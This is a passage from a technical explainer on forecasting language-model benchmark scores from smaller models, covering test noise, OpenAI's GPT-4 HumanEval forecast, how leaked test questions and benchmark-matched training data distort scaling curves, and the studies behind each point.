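The probability of the correct answer, B, rises with each model size, and the loss on it falls from 3.9 to 2.8 to 1.2. The medium model still gets the question wrong because its probability for C has risen even faster. Perhaps this is because 4.5 is the average of 6 and 3, an easy mistake for a model that has only begun to relate the numbers to each other. A forecaster who looked only at the probability of B would not predict this error.

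Schaeffer and colleagues calculated how closely the score on each question followed compute within five families of models, using twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-probability of the correct answer. Only about 40% did when the score was the correct answer's share of the total probability given to the answer choices. Scoring answers as simply right or wrong weakened the correlation further. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

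A smoother score does not solve the problem. Schaeffer and colleagues also tried the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the ideal ones (one for the correct answer, zero for the rest). It correlated with compute about as weakly as the correct answer's share of the probability, because both depend on the wrong options. They suggest forecasting the probabilities of the wrong answers as well. That may be hard, because Bhagia and colleagues got larger errors when they included the wrong options in their measure.

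These correlations are for single questions, so they overstate the difficulty of forecasting a whole test. Over thousands of questions, many of the individual swings cancel out. They don't cancel if many questions tend to prompt the same kind of mistake, since models may then start making it on all of them at about the same model size.

### Noise in the test itself

Part of a forecast's error comes from random variation in the target model's score. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) found that the ARC-Challenge accuracy of models with 1 billion parameters varied over a range of 1.7 points during the last 30 checkpoints of training. A forecast for such a model could be off by a point simply because training stopped at one checkpoint rather than another.

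They define two quantities for each test:

noise = standard deviation of the last checkpoints' scores / their mean

signal = largest gap between any two models' scores / mean score of all the models

The team measured noise across the checkpoints of one training run, and signal across different models trained with similar compute. A useful test has a high ratio of signal to noise, meaning it separates good models from poor ones by more than the random variation. Measuring noise from checkpoints requires no extra training. To check that this is a fair substitute for repeating the whole run, the team trained ten models with different starting parameters and ten with the data in a different order. The variation between those models closely matched the variation between checkpoints.

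Heineman and colleagues forecast the scores of a 13-billion-parameter model on 30 tests. Noisier tests had larger forecasting errors, with a correlation of 0.65, which means that noise explains less than half of the variation in error between tests. The ratio of signal to noise had a stronger correlation, 0.79, with how well the ranking of small models trained on different datasets matched the ranking of larger models trained on the same datasets.

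The table shows their relative errors for some of these tests, along with the errors in forecasting task loss.

| Test | Error in the score | Error in task loss |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| MMLU | 4.3% | 0.4% |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 7.6% | 27.8% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 9.2% | 7.9% |
| ARC-Challenge | 9.7% | 2.1% |
| MBPP (programming) | 23.6% | 1.0% |
| GSM-8K | 38.6% | 5.9% |
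| Average over all 30 tests | 2.3% | 0.4% |

Task loss was easier to forecast than the benchmark score on 73% of the tests, and the difference was greatest where small models solve almost no problems. The two forecasts are not directly comparable, because a developer who knows the task loss to within 1% still has to convert it into a score. That conversion can multiply the error, as it did for van Adrichem and colleagues on Delphi.

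Heineman and colleagues tested two ways to reduce noise. The first, averaging the results of each small model's last few checkpoints before fitting the curve, lowered the error in forecasting task loss on 20 of the 30 tests and roughly halved it on GSM-8K. The second was to drop the noisiest parts of a test. A subset of 16 of MMLU's 57 subjects had a higher signal-to-noise ratio than the full test. Some of the noise comes from faulty questions. Half of the 20 subjects with errors in at least 5% of their questions were among the 20 with the lowest ratios.

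Dropping noisy subjects also changes what the test measures. A team worried about biological weapons, for example, could not leave out virology even if it were one of them.

Noise also limits how much credit a close forecast deserves. If a model's score normally varies by 2 points between checkpoints, a forecast within half a point of the actual score was partly lucky, and a second forecast made the same way will probably be less accurate.

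### Forecasting which model will do better

Developers often need to know only which of several models or datasets will do best, which is easier to predict than each one's score. To find out, Patel and colleagues give each model worked solutions and measure how well it predicts them. A model that cannot yet solve a problem may still predict the right next step when given the earlier ones.

For each token of a solution, the researchers calculate ten measures, such as whether the token was among the model's five most likely choices and how widely the model's predictions were spread. They average each measure in eight ways that give more weight to some tokens, such as rare words, which makes 80 measures. A program learns from models' known scores on some tests how to combine these measures, then ranks models on other tests. Strong publicly available models wrote the solutions, and the researchers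 kept those with wrong final answers.

The method was tried on 18 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters and six difficult tests of mathematics, science, general knowledge and programming. On tests the method had not learned from, the predicted order matched the actual order with an average rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. Predictions based on loss on general web text reached only 0.36. The best single measure, chosen without seeing scores on those tests, reached 0.54, so most of the improvement came from combining several measures.

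The 0.81 is promising, but it covers only a few models, and some of them were also used to set the weights. The comparison also somewhat favours the new method, because loss on web text does not account for the test's subject. However, a rival method that used worked solutions reached only 0.33, so having the solutions is not enough by itself.

Patel and colleagues also used their measures to forecast how a model's accuracy would change later in its own training run. Over an 18-fold increase in compute, these forecasts had about half the error of forecasts based on loss or compute. Delphi's loss forecast extrapolated over a range about 17 times as wide.

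### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4

In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI described the best-known early forecast of a benchmark score. The test was HumanEval, in which a model writes short Python functions and a program checks whether they work. OpenAI fitted a simple law to models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute:

−(average of log pass rate) = α·C^(−k)

The pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed, C is training compute, and α and k are positive constants. OpenAI sorted the problems into six groups by how difficult smaller models had found them, and registered its predictions before GPT-4 finished training. It published a chart for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. It reported that the forecasts for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

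The six groups left out the 15 hardest of HumanEval's 164 problems, so the law covered only problems that the small models could already solve occasionally. OpenAI could predict how much more reliable GPT-4 would be at such problems, but the forecast is little evidence that it could predict abilities the small models lacked entirely, which matter most to a safety team. OpenAI also withheld GPT-4's training compute and the details of its data, so nobody outside the company can repeat the calculation.

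The same report describes a trend that did not hold. Larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones on hindsight neglect, a test in which a model has to judge whether a bet was sensible regardless of how it turned out. GPT-4 reversed the trend and scored close to 100%.

### Judging a published forecast

Four checks help in deciding how far to trust a reported error:

- Range extrapolated. Divide the target model's compute by that of the largest model used in the fit. Delphi's loss forecast covered a factor of about 300 and OpenAI's HumanEval forecast at least 1,000, while Krajewski and colleagues tested their law over a factor of 6.7. A small error over a short range does not imply a small error over a long one.
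- Timing. Look for a dated prediction made before the run finished. A researcher who already knows the result can try several curves and report the one that fits, perhaps without meaning to. Most of the errors reported in research papers come from tests of this retrospective kind.
- Number of seeds. Check how many times the team trained each model with a different random seed. Delphi has three runs at 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP but only one at 10^23, so it cannot show how much the largest model's results would vary. For hinted forecasts on Delphi, using one run per size instead of averaging three tripled the error.
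- Tests and questions excluded. Find out what the team dropped and why. Gadre and colleagues averaged 17 of their 46 tests, chosen because a small model already did well on them. If the ability of interest resembles the excluded tests more than the included ones, the reported error is probably too optimistic.

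## What copied test questions do to the scaling curve

When test questions leak into the training data, a model answers some of them from memory. Larger models memorise more from the same number of copies, and models that go on to train on plenty of fresh text forget much of what they memorised. A leak therefore changes the slope of the scaling curve as well as its height, so a forecaster can't correct for it by subtracting the same number of points from every model's score. The leak can make a forecast too high or too low.

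### A formula for the observed score

Let p be the clean score, and let q be the share of the test's questions that have copies in the training data. Let m be the chance that the model answers a copied question from memory when it would otherwise have got it wrong. On questions without copies, the model scores p. On copied questions, it scores p plus a fraction m of the remaining 1 − p. The observed score S is the weighted average of the two:

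S = (1 − q)·p + q·(p + m·(1 − p)) = p + q·m·(1 − p)

The last term is the inflation. If the clean score is 40%, half the questions have leaked and m is 0.5, the inflation is 15 points, so the observed score is 55%. The formula assumes that the leaked questions are about as hard as the rest and that memory never turns a right answer into a wrong one.

If q and m stay constant, inflation shrinks as p rises with scale, because fewer wrong answers remain for memorization to correct. Inflation grows with scale only if q·m rises proportionally faster than the share of wrong answers falls.

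### Capacity and dose

*The Contamination Paradox*, a 2025 workshop paper by Schaeffer, Liu and colleagues, attributes memorisation to capacity, meaning the number of parameters, and incentive, meaning how much the model can lower its training loss by memorising the test. The incentive depends on the dose, the share of training tokens copied from test items.

Training adjusts a model's parameters to lower its average loss, so it pushes the model much harder towards memorising a test when the data contains 100 copies than when it contains one. MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, has 5,000 test problems, which come to about 1.4 million tokens with their solutions. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 344 million parameters trains on about 6.9 billion tokens, and one copy of the test makes up 0.02% of them. If memorising the test lowered the loss on its tokens by 3, the average training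 loss would fall by roughly 0.0006 with one copy and 0.06 with 100.

This account explains why leaked questions raised scores considerably in many experiments, and more so in larger models, yet had almost no effect on overtrained models in others. A larger model has more capacity to memorise at any given dose, while overtraining on fresh text lowers the dose.

### Multiple-choice questions

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, measured score inflation in models with 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters. They mixed questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag, and split them into groups. They inserted each group's questions into the training data 4, 12, 36 or 144 times, one question at a time at random positions. (The results list 32 instead of 36.) They held out another 10,000 questions. The inflation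 is the difference between a model's scores on the copied and held-out questions, so measuring it doesn't require training a second, clean model.

This method only works if training on copies of one question doesn't help a model answer another. All seven benchmarks contained near-identical questions, so the team removed thousands of them. As a check, they compared a model trained without copied questions with one that scored over 97% on the copied questions in its training data. On held-out questions, the first model scored 41.9% and the second 42.2%, so training on the copies barely helped with other questions.

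When every model trained on the same 7 billion tokens, 4 copies of the test questions inflated scores by 5 points at 124 million parameters, 11 at 350 million and 20 at 1.6 billion. At 350 million parameters, more copies raised the inflation from 11 points to 25, 44 and then 51.

In a real ladder, larger models usually train on more text, so the team also trained each model size on its compute-optimal number of tokens. The table gives these models' scores and the values of m calculated from the formula, with q = 1 because every question in a copied group has copies.

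| Parameters | Clean score | Score with 4 copies | m, 4 copies | m, 12 copies | m, 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.94 |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.90 |

With 4 copies, m triples between the smallest model and the third, then almost stops rising. With 144 copies, m is already near its maximum in the smallest model and falls slightly as the models grow. Every model size gets the same number of copies, so the dose is lower for larger models. Up to 774 million parameters, the extra capacity outweighs the lower dose, and after that the two roughly cancel out. Four sizes are too few to show whether m would start rising again.

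Including a single copy of the test questions in the training data has a small effect. In preliminary runs, Bordt and colleagues found that one copy often changed accuracy by one or two points, which was within their margin of error. From their result with four copies, they estimate that one copy could add up to 3 points for a model with 774 million parameters. One copy of 10,000 questions is about 0.003% of that model's training tokens.

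Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *HUBBLE*, tested single copies in larger models. They trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 and 500 billion tokens, each with and without inserted text that included questions from several benchmarks, repeated up to 256 times. In models trained on 100 billion tokens, one copy raised accuracy on HellaSwag, on PIQA and on PopQA, a set of general-knowledge questions that the model answers in its own words. The 8-billion-parameter models memorised from fewer copies than the 1-billion-parameter ones, and training on 500 billion tokens weakened the effect.

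Training on copied test questions mostly did not help models answer other questions from the same benchmark. On WinoGrande, a set of puzzles about what a word refers to, models trained on the copies did worse on unseen questions than clean models did. When the WinoGrande questions were inserted as multiple-choice items but tested in a fill-in-the-blank version, accuracy fell as the number of copies rose. Memorization was turning right answers into wrong ones, which the formula for S rules out. A leak in one format can therefore lower a score in another.

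### Written solutions

Many newer tests require the model to write out a solution, which is harder to do from memory than picking an option. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of training on copies of one such test, MATH. They trained models of five sizes, from 34 to 344 million parameters, on 20 tokens per parameter. The training data was educational web text mixed with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the whole MATH test set. The copies replaced web text, so adding them didn't change the total number of tokens.

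Models this small can't solve competition problems, so their clean score is near zero. With p at zero and q at one, the formula reduces to S = m, so the test score directly measures memorization. Scores stayed near zero up to about 10 copies, then jumped to the maximum at around 100.

As on problems with several steps, the score stays near zero until the model gets almost every token right. If the model's average loss per token is ℓ, its chance of producing all T tokens of a solution correctly is e^(−ℓT). For a 200-token solution, a loss of 0.05 gives a chance of 0.005%, and a loss of 0.005 gives 37%.

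Schaeffer and colleagues found that the loss also changes over the course of a solution. For most models, the loss on token number t, and the resulting chance of completing T tokens, were approximately:

L(t) = E + A·t^(−α)

P(T) = exp(−E·(T − 1) − A·(T^(1−α) − 1) / (1 − α))

E is the level the loss approaches late in a solution, and A and α determine how it falls to that level. If E is clearly above zero, long solutions are almost impossible to reproduce. If E is near zero and α is above 1, the loss falls fast enough to limit the accumulated error, so the model's chance of reproducing the whole solution levels off above zero, however long the solution is.

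Results also depend on temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable token, so it can reproduce a memorized solution if each correct token is the most probable one. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, but only about halved the scores of models trained on 10 or fewer copies. So m depends on how the developer runs the test as well as on the model, and a forecaster has to score the ladder and the target at the same temperature.

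To see whether the copies had taught any mathematics, the team reworded some test problems without changing the numbers and changed only the numbers in others. The gain vanished in both cases. In the results they list, no model solved more than 0.04% of the changed problems, or two in 5,000. This shows that the high scores came from memory. It is weaker evidence that copies never teach anything, because models that start at zero could improve a little without solving any more competition problems.

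### A lower floor for the loss

Schaeffer and colleagues also fitted the usual scaling law to the loss on the MATH test set, separately for each number of copies R:

L(C, R) = E(R) + A(R)·C^(−α(R))

The fitted irreducible loss E fell from 3.594 without copies to 0.035 with 316 copies, which raises the typical probability of the next token from about 3% to 97%. With even one copy, nearly all the models had a loss below 3.594. Taken literally, this means that adding one copy of the test lowers the loss more than training on clean data with unlimited computing power.

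There are good reasons not to take the fitted floor literally. Each curve has three constants, fitted to at most five models whose compute spans only a factor of about 100, so the fit cannot locate a floor that lies far beyond the data. A clean floor of 3.594 would also mean that no model trained on this web text, however large, could predict mathematical solutions much better than these tiny ones do, which is hard to believe.

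The doses at the top of the range are also extreme. For the smallest model, 316 copies make up about 65% of all training tokens, and for the largest about 6%. An accidental leak is much closer to a single copy, which is 0.2% of the smallest model's data and 0.02% of the largest's. Because the dose falls tenfold from the smallest model to the largest, a curve for a fixed number of copies combines the effects of capacity and dose.

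The result still matters for forecasting because the exponent and the multiplier changed along with the floor. If the small models are clean but the target model is contaminated, shifting the curve down won't correct the forecast. Contamination also affects forecasts that predict task loss first and then convert it to accuracy. A single copy lowered the loss on the solutions but left the score near zero, so a conversion curve fitted to clean models would overestimate the contaminated model's accuracy.

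### Forgetting during overtraining

Overtraining weakens the effect of copies, provided the additional text is new. Bordt and colleagues gave a model with 124 million parameters 12 copies of each question, spread over the run. At twice the compute-optimal number of tokens the inflation was 18 points, and at fifteen times it was too small to distinguish from zero. (With the compute-optimal number itself it was 15 points, so the decline isn't perfectly smooth.)

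They then inserted all the copies early, between one and two times the compute-optimal number of tokens, and tracked the effect as training continued. At three times the compute-optimal number, every group of copied questions still had an inflated score. By seven times, even the questions with 144 copies showed no advantage. When the model instead trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the advantage shrank but levelled off above zero. Repeated text may therefore not remove the effect of a leak as fully as new text does, which matters for models like Beam that repeat some of their data.

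The same happened in a larger model that was already well into its training. Adding four copies of four benchmarks to the training data of a checkpoint of the open model OLMo-7B raised its accuracy by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had gone, although scores on HellaSwag and PIQA were still about 2 points too high. OLMo-7B has 5.9 times as many parameters as OLMo-1B and needed about 5.9 times as many tokens to forget the benchmarks. Two model sizes are weak evidence for a general rule, but if this one held, a leak would fade after the same number of tokens per parameter in models of any size.

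Schaeffer and colleagues found a similar pattern on MATH when they trained models on up to 16 times the compute-optimal amount of text. Extra fresh text lowered test loss for clean models but raised it for contaminated ones. The increase occurred with 32 or more copies of the test questions in models with 34 million parameters, and with as few as one copy in models with 93 million.

Forgetting comes partly from weight decay, a standard part of training that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. Bordt and colleagues calculate how much of an early update survives directly in the final parameters:

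w = (1 − γ₁λ)·(1 − γ₂λ)·…·(1 − γₙλ)

Here λ is the weight decay strength, n is the number of later steps, and γ₁ to γₙ are the learning rates at those steps, which set how far the parameters move. If γ stays at 0.0003 and λ is 0.1, about 5% of an update is left after 100,000 steps. In their experiments, models forgot faster than this. Applied to published training settings, the calculation suggests that by the end of training, OLMo-7B had forgotten the first 40% of its data and Llama 3 405B the first 10%. For Llama 3 they had to assume the value of λ, and nobody has tested the result directly on a model of that size.

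To predict how much copied text the target model will remember, a developer needs to know when in training the text appeared as well as the dose. Wei and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models on the same inserted text at different times. A model that saw it only in the first quarter of training had memorised none of it by the end, while a model that saw it only in the last quarter memorised more than one that saw it throughout. Bordt and colleagues found that evenly spread copies had the strongest effect. But their copies fell at random over the whole run, so even their "late" questions had also appeared early, which makes it a much weaker test of timing.

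### What post-training brings back

The effect of leaked test questions can seem to fade, then return when the developer trains the finished model further. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, trained four released Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models, with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, on 25 billion more tokens each. In one version, the first 2 billion tokens contained five copies of the test questions from GSM-8K and from the programming benchmark MBPP. The contaminated models' scores jumped, then fell to about the same level as the clean models' scores by the end of the 25 billion tokens.

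Each model then went through one of two kinds of post-training on practice problems that didn't include the test questions. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, it tries problems itself and gets a reward for correct answers. Both methods restored the contaminated models' advantage. In all but one case, these models scored more than 2 points higher than the clean ones, and the largest gap was about 4 points.

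Kocyigit and Yildirim used control benchmarks to test whether the advantage was real skill. The control for GSM-8K was GSMPlus, which consists of altered GSM-8K problems. They subtracted the contaminated model's gain on GSMPlus from its gain on GSM-8K to isolate the part that doesn't carry over. This part grew with model size after supervised fine-tuning but shrank after reinforcement learning, turning negative in larger models. They conclude that larger models trained with reinforcement learning gain more general ability from leaked material.

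That conclusion needs some caution because GSMPlus problems are edited versions of the leaked ones, so a model might reuse a memorised solution without having improved at mathematics in general. The trends also come from four models in two families, and the published error bars exclude variation between training runs.

Fine-tuning can also have the opposite effect. When Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned their models on MATH's practice problems, the test loss fell for models with fewer than 10 copies and rose for those with more. On problems with changed numbers, the loss fell in 14 of 17 cases, so most of the models had become better at predicting new solutions while forgetting the memorised ones. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they differ in dose, model size and whether they measured loss or accuracy. After pre-training, m can therefore rise or fall. If the ladder's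 scores come from before post-training and the target's from after it, the forecaster is comparing two different values of m.

### Which way the forecast errs

When test questions have leaked into the training data, a forecast can be wrong about the observed score S, the clean score p, or both, and it can be too high for one and too low for the other. Once the target model is finished, the developer sees only the error in S.

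The sign of each error follows from the share of wrong answers. Rearranging the formula for S gives:

1 − S = (1 − p)·(1 − q·m)

log(1 − S) = log(1 − p) + log(1 − q·m)

The term log(1 − p) is the clean trend, and log(1 − q·m) is the effect of memory, which is zero without a leak and negative with one. If the clean trend is a straight line against the logarithm of compute and the forecaster fits a straight line to the ladder's observed results, the forecast extrapolates both terms. It gets S wrong if the memory term at the target differs from its extrapolated value, and it gets p wrong whenever that extrapolated value isn't zero.

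In the invented example below, the ladder has three models, each with ten times the compute of the one before, and the target has 100 times the compute of the largest of them. The clean scores are 20%, 36% and 49% on the ladder and 67.2% for the target. Half of the test has leaked. A plus sign means the forecast is too high.

| m on the ladder | m in the target | Forecast | Observed score S | Error for S | Error for p |
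|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.4 | 73.8% | 73.8% | 0 | +6.6 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.9 | 77.7% | 82.0% | −4.3 | +10.5 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.5 | 77.7% | 75.4% | +2.3 | +10.5 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 67.2% | 75.4% | −8.2 | 0 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.05 | 73.8% | 68.1% | +5.7 | +6.6 |
| 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.2 | 64.9% | 70.5% | −5.6 | −2.3 |

If m is constant, the forecast is exactly right for S and too high for p. This is the earlier case in which the ladder and the target have the same leak.

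If m is still rising at the top of the ladder, the forecast includes growth in memorization as if it were growth in ability, so it overestimates p. Because m can't exceed 1, it must eventually level off, and a forecast that continues the steep part will then overestimate S as well. But if m keeps climbing quickly enough beyond the ladder, the forecast will underestimate S.

A ladder that shows no memorisation gives a good forecast of p but too low a forecast of S if the target does memorise. This could easily happen on tests with written solutions, where scores stay near zero until the model has memorised the solutions almost perfectly. It could also happen because of how developers build ladders. If a small model trains on a random twentieth of the target's documents, and each leaked question appears in only one document, the small model trains on only about a twentieth of the leaked questions,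 so q rises with model size even if m doesn't.

If the ladder is compute-optimal and the target is overtrained on fresh text, m is lower for the target than for the ladder, and the forecast is too high for both S and p. The developer may conclude that the larger model underperformed, even though its clean score is exactly on trend. If m falls along the ladder, for instance because the larger models are more overtrained, observed scores rise more slowly than ability. That can make the forecast too low even for p, which is the worse direction of error for a safety team.

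The scores published by Bordt and colleagues allow a small test with real models. I fitted a straight line to the log share of wrong answers against the log of model size for their three smaller models, then extended it to the model with 1.6 billion parameters. For questions with 4 copies, the line forecasts a score of 69.0%, and the model scored 67.6%. Its clean score was 52.1%, so the forecast was 1.4 points too high for S and 16.9 points too high for p. The same method applied to the held-out questions forecasts 51.1%, about one point below the clean score. The test extrapolates only to about twice the size of the largest model in the fit, but it shows how a contaminated ladder can look reliable.

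### Forecasting memorisation in larger models

A developer has to forecast m for the target to know which row of the table applies. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023), Biderman and colleagues studied a related problem, predicting whether a large model would memorise a particular string of text. Schaeffer and colleagues summarise the result as showing that accurate prediction is possible but may take a substantial part of the target's training compute. A developer who spends 1% of the budget on a ladder would not have that much compute.

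A forecaster may not need to predict each string, though. The formula uses the average of m over thousands of questions, which may be easier to predict, just as an average score is easier to predict than the answer to one question. Schaeffer and colleagues cite Carlini and colleagues (2023), who found that the amount of text models reproduced word for word rose steadily with the logarithm of model size and of the number of copies. That pattern might be regular enough to extrapolate over a short range. It can't continue indefinitely, because m can't exceed 1, and it doesn't account for what the model forgets during overtraining.

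All of these experiments are small compared with current commercial training runs. Beam's training used about 130 times as much compute as the largest run by Wei and colleagues, roughly 10,000 times as much as the largest model Bordt and colleagues trained from scratch, and more than 200,000 times as much as the largest compute-optimal model in the MATH study. Models as small as those in the MATH study also have almost no mathematical ability, so they can't show how memorization and reasoning combine in a model that has partly memorized a problem and can work out the rest.

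The little evidence from larger models is mixed. According to Bordt and colleagues, the developers of Llama 3 estimated that overlap with the training data might have raised its scores by up to 8 points on PIQA and 14 on HellaSwag. Its 70-billion-parameter version had trained on more than ten times the compute-optimal number of tokens, a range in which the small models had forgotten the copied questions. But the estimate compares questions that overlap with the training data to questions that don't, so it would be too high if the overlapping questions were easier to begin with.

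## When training data covers the tested subject without copying the test

A forecast can also be badly wrong even when no test question has leaked. If the developer trains the target on a different data mixture from the ladder's, for example one with more mathematics, the target follows a different curve, and fitting the ladder's curve more carefully won't help.

Researchers often express the difference between two mixtures as a compute multiplier. A mixture has a multiplier of k if a model trained on it needs only 1/k of the compute to reach the same score. In the one-step formula of Krajewski and colleagues, this amounts to replacing C with k·C:

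−log Q = A / (k·C)^α

In the earlier example with that formula, the ladder predicted a score of 67% at 10^23 FLOP on a test with four options. If the target's mixture has a multiplier of 5, the model will score 73%. Because no test questions have leaked, the clean score is also 73%, so the developer has underestimated what the model can do on that test.

Sometimes the developer changes the target's training mixture only near the end of the run, by adding a final stage of textbooks, worked problems or code. These tokens hardly change the total compute, so the score rises while the input to the formula stays almost the same. They may also have a disproportionate effect, since Wei and colleagues found that models retain text best when it appears late in training.

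### Data chosen to match a benchmark

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) gives measured values for k. The researchers, working at Apple, selected web documents by their similarity to benchmark questions:

1. An embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists, processed the benchmarks' practice questions and 10 million web documents.
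2. Each question ranked the documents by similarity, and each document kept the best rank that any question gave it.
3. A small classifier learned to recognise the top tenth of these documents. The team ran it on the full collection and kept the highest-scoring 10% of the tokens.

The team trained 53 models on each dataset, with up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP, and fitted two-step scaling curves to the results. The matched data's multiplier, averaged over ten standard tests, was 4.7 compared with unfiltered data and between 1.8 and 2.8 compared with the best existing filters.

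The multiplier varied widely between tests. On one of the two web collections, it was 10.4 for ARC-Easy (school science questions), 5.2 for MMLU and 1.8 for WinoGrande, all relative to unfiltered data. So a forecaster can't correct for a new mixture by applying one multiplier to every test.

Matching the data to a single test had stronger effects. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 140 billion tokens scored 53% on MMLU when the team matched its data to MMLU, and 28% when they matched it to WinoGrande. Guessing gives 25%. A ladder trained on the WinoGrande-matched data would show almost no progress on MMLU at a size where one trained on the MMLU-matched data already shows a clear trend.

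The multiplier also changes with scale. The team compared models trained on the best-matching 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of the tokens. The strictest filter gave the highest scores below about 10^21 FLOP, the 10% filter did best around 10^22, and the fitted curves favour 30% beyond 10^23. The best percentage to keep roughly followed this formula:

F(C) = 4 × 10^(−5) · C^0.25

The curves for different mixtures cross, so the mixture that works best for small models may not be the best at the target's size. Measuring k on the ladder doesn't solve this, because k itself then has to be extrapolated. The crossing is clearest when models are compute-optimal. When the team trained models of a fixed size for longer, the best filter loosened much more slowly.

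Strict filters also leave too little text for a long training run. The best-matching 10% of that collection contains 630 billion tokens, and a run as long as Beam's would need about 38 passes over them. The small models in a ladder can train on a narrow dataset that is too small for the target, but the developer then has to use a different mixture for the target.

Copied test questions don't seem to explain these gains. Removing documents that shared long strings with the test questions lowered the average score by only 0.2 points. That check would miss paraphrased questions, which choosing the documents most similar to a benchmark would tend to collect. But even the top-ranked documents were only moderately similar to the benchmark questions, so paraphrases are less likely to account for much of the gain.

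Although the ten tests were varied, the gains on them did not carry over to 39 other tests. With 7 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the model trained on matched data averaged 66.5% on the ten tests, against 64.8% for a model trained with a standard filter. On the other 39, it averaged 44.2%, against 46.3% for the standard-filter model. A developer could therefore expect matched data to raise scores on the ten tests without improving the model overall.

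### Equal loss, different scores

In *Capability Salience Vector*, Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025) found that measuring a model's loss on relevant text is not enough to account for differences in training data, even though training on more relevant data should lower that loss. They trained two series of models on the same sources in different proportions, and at equal compute the two series scored differently on HellaSwag and on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks. The researchers also compared publicly available models and found that models with the same average loss on text from several benchmarks could have quite different scores on MMLU and BBH.

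They attribute this to the average weighting every token equally. In a worked solution to the tap problem, predicting the "2" requires solving the problem, but predicting "hours" after it requires almost no mathematics. A model trained on more general text may predict the easy tokens better, and one trained on more mathematics may predict the hard ones better, yet both can have the same average.

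Ge and colleagues therefore give each token a weight:

S = −(1/n) · Σ wᵢ · log pᵢ

Acc = γ + (1 − γ) / (1 + e^(−α(S − β)))

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gives to token i, wᵢ is the token's weight, n is the number of characters in the text, and γ is the score from guessing. A small language model with one additional trained layer assigns the weights. Training alternates between fitting α and β and adjusting the weights, to bring the predicted accuracies closer to the known scores of many models. The text consists of only 550 examples.

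The team fitted the weights on smaller public models and tested them on larger ones. The table converts the team's published squared errors into typical errors in percentage points.

| Test | Weighted loss | Average loss | Task loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 3.8 | 15.5 | 18.2 |
| BBH | 4.8 | 24.1 | 28.8 |
| GSM-8K | 7.9 | 27.3 | 31.4 |
| HellaSwag | 6.7 | 5.6 | 18.2 |

Task loss, which Bhagia and colleagues recommend, did worst on every test. The two results are compatible because Bhagia and colleagues used one training mixture, while this comparison covers many model families, including models tuned for chat. The loss on a correct answer depends partly on how often answers written that way appear in a model's training data. This dependence matters less within one mixture, since every model is trained on the same kind of text.

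The weighted loss converts a model's measured losses into a score, so to predict the score of a model that doesn't exist yet, a developer still has to forecast its losses. Ge and colleagues report a typical error of about 1 point for their own two series, but they fitted the weights partly on early checkpoints from both. The method also learns from observed scores, so if some are inflated, the weights will help predict inflated scores.

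### Practice on the test's task

Training data can raise a score by teaching a model how to take the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. The term covers adding instructions or question-and-answer templates to pre-training data, and choosing a data mixture by its effect on benchmark scores. They don't consider it cheating, and they doubt anyone could prevent it.

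They compared 56 base models, meaning models that had not yet been tuned to follow instructions, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They split them at November 2023, when developers' reports began to mention such practices, and fitted this formula:

Acc = α·max(0, log C − c) + θ·N + r

- r is the score from guessing.
- c is the point of emergence, the log of the compute at which scores start to rise above guessing.
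- α sets how fast they rise after that.
- N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal compute.

The newer models' lead was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM-8K. The team then fine-tuned every model on the same practice data and tested the models again. The practice data was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM-8K. Older models improved far more than newer ones, and the lead became small and statistically insignificant on both tests.

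Three passes over the mathematics practice problems come to about 600 million tokens, or 0.04% of the number used to pre-train Chinchilla. Someone forecasting scores could easily leave out a final stage this small.

To test the explanation, the team took only older models and trained one of the two groups being compared on the practice data. This created a gap much like the one between older and newer models. Fine-tuning both groups on the practice data then removed the gap.

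Before practice, Qwen 1.5 looked much better than Llama 2 at equal compute, and every Pythia model scored no better than guessing. After practice, all three families followed similar trends. Practice moved the 56 models an average of 7.7 places in the GSM-8K ranking, and one model moved 21 places.

These results matter for Ruan's method, which gives each model family a constant for how efficiently it turns compute into ability. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that task practice may be the main source of differences in efficiency between families. If so, the constant will change whenever a developer adds practice material to the training data of the next model in a family.

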